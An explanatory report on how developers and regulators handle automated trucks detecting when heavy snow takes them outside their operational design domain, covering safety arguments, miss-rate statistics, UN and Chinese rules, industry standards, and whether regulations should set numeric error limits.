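Loba and colleagues want developers to write the safety argument while they design the vehicle. Those who write it at the end tend to shape their claims around the evidence they already have. A developer with 50,000 daytime images of snow might claim that the truck recognises snow, and never notice that nobody had tested it at night. Loba and colleagues say this bias has led to severe incidents in aviation, and they cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

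### Safety performance indicators

A safety argument can also become wrong after release, for instance if trucks start driving in a snowier region. Developers therefore attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a quantity they measure in service, with a threshold beyond which the claim may no longer hold. Loba and colleagues suggest the false-negative rate of snowfall detection as an indicator for the snowfall claim. For the response claim, they suggest the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that end with the vehicle in a safe state.

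When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause and may then narrow the ODD, change the sensors or revise the argument. Loba and colleagues also expect some early violations to lead only to a new threshold. Changing the threshold is reasonable if the old one was a guess, but a developer could also keep raising it until the violations stopped. This is harder to do if the threshold is based on the harm a missed snowfall can cause rather than on the detector's past performance.

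The indicator for manoeuvres counts only those that the truck starts, and the truck starts none in a heavy snowfall that it fails to recognise. If the truck fails to recognise half of all heavy snowfalls but every manoeuvre it starts succeeds, the indicator is still 100%.

The false-negative rate for snowfall covers these missed cases, but it must be converted to a false-positive rate for the ODD, because another check may still return "outside". If the detector misses 8% of heavy snowfalls and other checks, such as one for lane markings, return "outside" in 30% of the missed cases, the false-positive rate is 0.08 × 0.7, or 5.6%. This rate is for snow alone, and the rate for all exits also depends on how often rain, roadworks and other causes occur and how often the truck misses them.

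### Why the trucks cannot measure their own misses

A truck's log records the detector's output rather than the actual weather. Suppose two hypothetical fleets each drive for 10,000 hours, and every heavy-snow alarm is correct.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with the output "heavy snow" | 100 | 100 |
| Hours with the output "no heavy snow" | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Hours of heavy snow missed | 0 | 100 |
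| Miss rate | 0% | 50% |

The fleets' logs contain only the first two rows, so the logs are identical. Crashes would reveal a few of Fleet B's misses, but most misses on an empty road would leave no evidence, as with Tesla's visibility detector.

Checking a random sample of the recordings can overlook much of the heavy snow that the detector missed. Suppose staff review 300 of the 9,900 hours in which the detector returned "no heavy snow" and find none. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the 9,900 hours, or almost 100 hours, could still contain heavy snow. The detector could therefore have missed nearly half of all the heavy snow.

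An independent weather record is more efficient, because the developer can start from the hours in which it snowed heavily and look up what the detector returned. Roadside weather stations or visibility sensors on some of the trucks could supply this record. It has to be very accurate about ordinary weather. If it wrongly listed 1% of Fleet A's 9,900 clear hours as heavy snow, the fleet's perfect detector would appear to have missed 99 hours out of 199. A station several kilometres from the road could easily make such errors when showers are local, so someone would have to review each disagreement between the record and the detector. Even with a perfect record, the developer would need about 300 separate heavy snowfalls without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, by the calculation used for the imaginary carmaker.

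### What the rules require at activation and exit

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. Within its ODD and declared limits, the system must be "free from unreasonable risks for the driver, passengers and other road users", as quoted in *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022) by DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry. The regulation allows the system to switch on only if the road and the environmental conditions permit it, and requires a takeover request when they no longer do.

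UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance at Level 2 and leaves more to the driver. Bocharov (2021) presented the plans for it, which distinguished requirements that a system must always meet from those it need only generally meet. This distinction allows for the effect of a system's limits on what it can do. The plans also provided that "the manufacturer must describe the system boundaries", but a duty to describe limits is much weaker than a duty to enforce them.

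French traffic law goes further for automated driving. According to DGITM, the system must request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold, and when it expects they probably will not hold during the manoeuvre. A truck that detects thickening snow would therefore have to request a takeover before the snow became heavy.

DGITM also proposes that a system, or supporting equipment outside the vehicle, must be able to observe every limit of its ODD. This would rule out limits that nobody can enforce. But if a developer deleted such a limit, the truck could drive in the condition it cannot detect, as with smoke under Shakeri's permissive assumption. DGITM warns that in practice a system may not recognize conditions at the boundary, for example when fog or rain reduces visibility.

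The newest UN rules, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, cover automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. One version is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other also suits other systems of certification. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the regulator, NHTSA, had requested public comments in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

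Regulation 185, the version for type approval, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it becomes a regulation after six months unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries and organisations object. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption.

The January draft of the global version requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather and lighting, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft's performance requirements for the automated driving system (ADS) are mostly qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer must justify the vehicle's safety in a safety case, which is a safety argument together with its evidence.

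Both versions come with non-binding guidance that has an entry on operation outside the ODD. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposal to replace "violation" in this entry with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and tidy up the wording on activation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that also covers the UN rules, reports that a November 2026 revision allows a system to combine its sensor data with information such as maps when it drives.

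China has a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026. According to the guide, it covers activation and exit, and requires systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. It replaces a voluntary standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), under which a system must "continuously identify whether its operational design conditions (ODC) are met". ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026) defines these conditions to include the state of the vehicle and of the driver as well as the ODD.

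The new standard is more specific about what happens after an unanswered takeover request. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can switch the system on again only after restarting the powertrain. This prevents the driver from pressing the button repeatedly until the detector makes a mistake, though the detector may make the same mistake after a restart.

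China has issued a separate mandatory standard for Level 2, GB 47955-2026. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), it includes requirements for driver interaction, user manuals and training, and authorities will check systems through track tests, road trials and document reviews.

The strictest wording is in Article 96 of a draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which would require manufacturers and importers to ensure that automated driving cannot be switched on outside its design conditions. Taken literally, this permits no false-positive activations. No trained snow detector could meet that standard or be proven to meet it by any number of trials. In the guide's summary, the article also covers only activation, so it would not by itself apply to a truck whose automation was switched on in clear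 weather and later failed to detect snow.

| New rule | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Draft; period for objections ends in late January 2027 | United Nations |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Gasgoo |
| GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4, except automated parking | Applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 | GlobalAutoRegs |
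| Revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Vehicles on China's roads | Draft, not enacted | *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* |

None of these rules appears to set a numerical limit on false-positive detections. The drafts of the UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The UN guidance's templates for reporting events in service contain thresholds for critical occurrences, but these do not limit how often a detector may err.

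### What the standards add

The rules leave the safety argument to the manufacturer, so technical standards influence what goes into it. Loba and colleagues write the trucks' ODD in the vocabulary of ISO 34503, so that a supplier, a manufacturer and a regulator can describe roads and snowfall with the same attributes. The standard gives no guidance on how often a detector may miss the snow.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, covers the safety argument as a whole. Loba and colleagues cite it for safety performance indicators. They also quote another paper's view that under UL 4600 the safety case can be the basis of product development, whereas developers can read ISO 26262, an older car standard, as letting them finish the safety case just before release.

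ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, guides developers in building a safety argument for a learned component and maintaining that argument throughout the system's life. It also notes that operating conditions can affect whether the argument remains valid. Evidence gathered in Bavaria for a snow detector, for example, may not hold during the polar night in northern Norway, even if the ODD permits night driving in both places.

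These standards help a developer find missing evidence, but compliance alone does not establish that the truck is safe. Loba and colleagues warn against treating a safety argument as a checklist of documents that standards require. They also cite the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) as requiring a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles in the European Union.

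### Whether a rule should set a number

A numerical limit would let a regulator compare detectors. Two manufacturers can each submit a well-written argument that their trucks recognise heavy snow, even if one truck misses 1% of snowfalls and the other misses 20%. Without a limit, the worse truck will be rejected only if an assessor asks for the figure and is willing to call it too high.

Railways already set numerical limits on hazardous failures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom (2026), describes four safety levels for railway functions. The least strict tolerates fewer than one hazardous failure in 100,000 hours, and the strictest fewer than one in 100 million. According to the paper, AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which is far too low, and railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical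 functions.

Comparing a classifier's accuracy with a limit on failures per hour requires knowing how often the truck drives into heavy snow. Suppose it does so once every 100 hours and misses the snow 1% of the time, which gives one missed exit every 10,000 hours. If every missed exit were hazardous, the truck would have to miss fewer than 0.1% of snowfalls to reach the least strict railway level, and fewer than one in a million to reach the strictest. Testing alone could not support the stricter figure, because it would take about three million separate snowfalls. A truck that has an independent sensor, or that seldom drives in winter, could meet the same hourly limit with a worse camera classifier.

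A limit on the whole gate would therefore leave manufacturers free to choose their technology. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, welcomes the UN rules partly because they do not tie companies to one technical solution (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). A limit on the error rate of camera classifiers would fit that aim less well.

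The stronger objection is that a manufacturer can influence the miss rate by choosing how long the test allows for detection. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of heavy snowfalls within ten seconds and 99% within a minute. It would fail a 2% limit on misses if the test allowed ten seconds, but pass if the test allowed a minute, in which the truck travels 1.3 kilometres at 80 km/h.

Manufacturers also write the ODD, which determines what counts as an error. Suppose the ODD requires visibility of at least 500 metres, and a detector is tested on 100 snowfalls with less. It wrongly classifies 8 of the 20 with visibility between 400 and 500 metres as inside the ODD, and 1 of the other 80. Its false-positive rate is 9%. If the manufacturer lowers the minimum visibility to 400 metres, those 20 snowfalls become part of the ODD and the rate falls to 1.25%. The truck then meets a 2% limit on false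 positives because its manufacturer has allowed it to drive in worse weather.

A useful limit would therefore need a fixed test that states the visibility range, the time allowed and what counts as a separate trial. It would also need a cap on needless refusals, since a detector that always returned "outside" would never produce a false positive. China is closer than the UN to having such common tests. According to the Chinese guide, independent testers will use national standards for track, road and simulation tests under GB 44721-2026. But manufacturers can tune a detector to a test they know in advance, so the testers would have to keep some snow scenes secret and replace them regularly.

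Fixed tests cannot cover every ODD, so manufacturers would still need a safety argument for the conditions the tests leave out. Regulators could at least require that argument to include the miss rate for each excluded condition and how it was obtained. This requirement could perhaps be added to the UN rules as they are amended. In November 2026, seven governments and blocs, including China, the European Union and the United States, proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

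Manufacturers would probably resist publishing the figures. DGITM considers detection and recognition capabilities probably the most sensitive information for industrial secrecy. Manufacturers could submit the figures to the regulator in confidence, but then buyers could not use them to compare trucks.
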